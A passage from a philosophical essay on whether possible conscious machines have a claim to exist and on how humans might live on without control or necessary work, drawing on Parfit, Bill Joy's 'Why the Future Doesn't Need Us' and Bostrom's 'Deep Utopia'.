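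No generation has the authority to decide for later people who are going to exist. If the people of 2050 handed all land and armies to machines, the people of 2100 could fairly complain that nobody had asked them. But if everyone in one generation freely decided to have no children, there would be no later generation to complain. That decision would wrong their unborn grandchildren only if possible people have a claim to exist.

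Supporters of succession could then use the same principle. People who refuse to create happy machines are also deciding for others without asking them, since the machines might have been glad to exist. An opponent who counts the human beings who might have lived must also count the machines that might have.

The simplest view is that nobody who might have existed has a claim to be brought into existence. If we never build a machine, there is no machine that we have let down. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) question this view in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, arguing that nothing in the moral theories used by Finneron-Burns and the philosopher Johann Frick rules out such a claim. They draw on Parfit, who thought that coming into existence could benefit someone even if never existing would not have been worse for them.

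Parfit's idea is plausible when applied to someone who exists, since a happy person can be grateful to her parents. It is harder to see how her parents would have wronged her if they had stopped at two children and never had her. There are also far too many possible beings for anyone to satisfy all their claims to exist. Some longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, estimate that the universe could support at least $10^{58}$ digital people. If all of them had full claims to exist, even a one in $10^{40}$ chance of creating them would outweigh the claims of everyone alive today.

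Even if possible beings have some claim to be born, it doesn't follow that people must make way for them. Possible human grandchildren would have the same kind of claim, and a claim to be born is different from a claim to somebody else's home. A couple might have a good reason to adopt a child but no reason to give him their daughter's bedroom and send her away.

Once conscious machines existed, people would have to take their interests seriously. This is a reason to decide how many to build, and what they would be entitled to, before building any. Otherwise a company could create a billion conscious machines and then argue that the rest of us had no right to refuse them what they needed.

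### Living on without control or necessary work

People could also survive but lose much of what these arguments are meant to protect. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, discussed this possibility in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a 2000 essay in *Wired*. He had been alarmed by a passage in one of Kurzweil's books about a society that lets machines make more and more decisions because machines make better ones than people do. Eventually the decisions become so complicated that people can't make them, and switching the machines off would be suicide.

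In the passage's other scenario, a small elite controls the machines and no longer needs anyone else's work. If the elite is kind, it keeps everyone healthy, gives them hobbies and treats anyone who is dissatisfied. These people might be happy, but they would have no more freedom than pets. Joy then discovered that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had badly injured one of Joy's friends. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but couldn't dismiss his reasoning.

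Joy proposed that people give up research into the most dangerous technologies, especially machines and organisms that could copy themselves, but that proposal has to overcome the competition Vinge describes. The passage also raises a separate question about what is wrong with being a well-kept pet. One problem is that a pet's comfort depends on its owner, and the pet can do nothing if the owner loses interest. Another is that adults want to run their own lives even when someone else would run them better. Few people, for example, would let a stranger choose their spouse, however good the stranger's record.

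Losing control is different from losing necessary work. Pensioners can stop working and still vote, while a prisoner in a workshop has work but little control. Bostrom mostly sets control aside in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He assumes everything has gone well and asks what people would do in a "solved world", where technology can do everything better than they can.

People who lost their jobs to technology would at first have more time for exercise, study and raising children. But technology might then make their efforts in these areas unnecessary too. A pill might keep them fit, a device might put French straight into their brains, and a robot might be a more patient parent. Bostrom calls this deep redundancy. Scheffler's cancer researcher would stop her work for a different reason in Bostrom's world than in Scheffler's. Somebody would have cured cancer, so her project would have succeeded, but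 she would still have to find something else to do.

Bostrom suggests that pleasure and the contemplation of beauty could remain, since neither needs a further purpose. He also suggests that people could give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do. Golfers could carry the ball to the hole, but they accept rules that make getting it there difficult because they enjoy the challenge. Chess is some evidence that this works, since people still devote their lives to the game even though computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s.

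However, chess players today live in a world where much else needs doing, so their experience may not show what life would be like if every difficulty were optional. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only large factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time but borrowed about half as many library books as before. But they were also poor and anxious, unlike the people in Bostrom's utopia. Retired people with good pensions are a better comparison, and many of them enjoy life, although they can look back on work that others needed.

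Some purposes might survive because it matters who fulfils them. If a man wants his oldest friend to speak at his wedding, a better speech by a machine is no substitute. Parents may want to raise their own children, and worshippers may want a human priest. People would then still need one another, even if not for food or medicine. This depends on people continuing to prefer human company, and machines designed to be charming could weaken that preference.

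People who kept control could also reserve some work for themselves, such as serving on juries or teaching small children. The harm from doing so would rise with the stakes. If a machine surgeon lost one patient in ten thousand and a human surgeon lost one in a hundred, reserving a million operations for humans would mean 9,900 extra deaths, which would be hard to justify as a way to give surgeons work.
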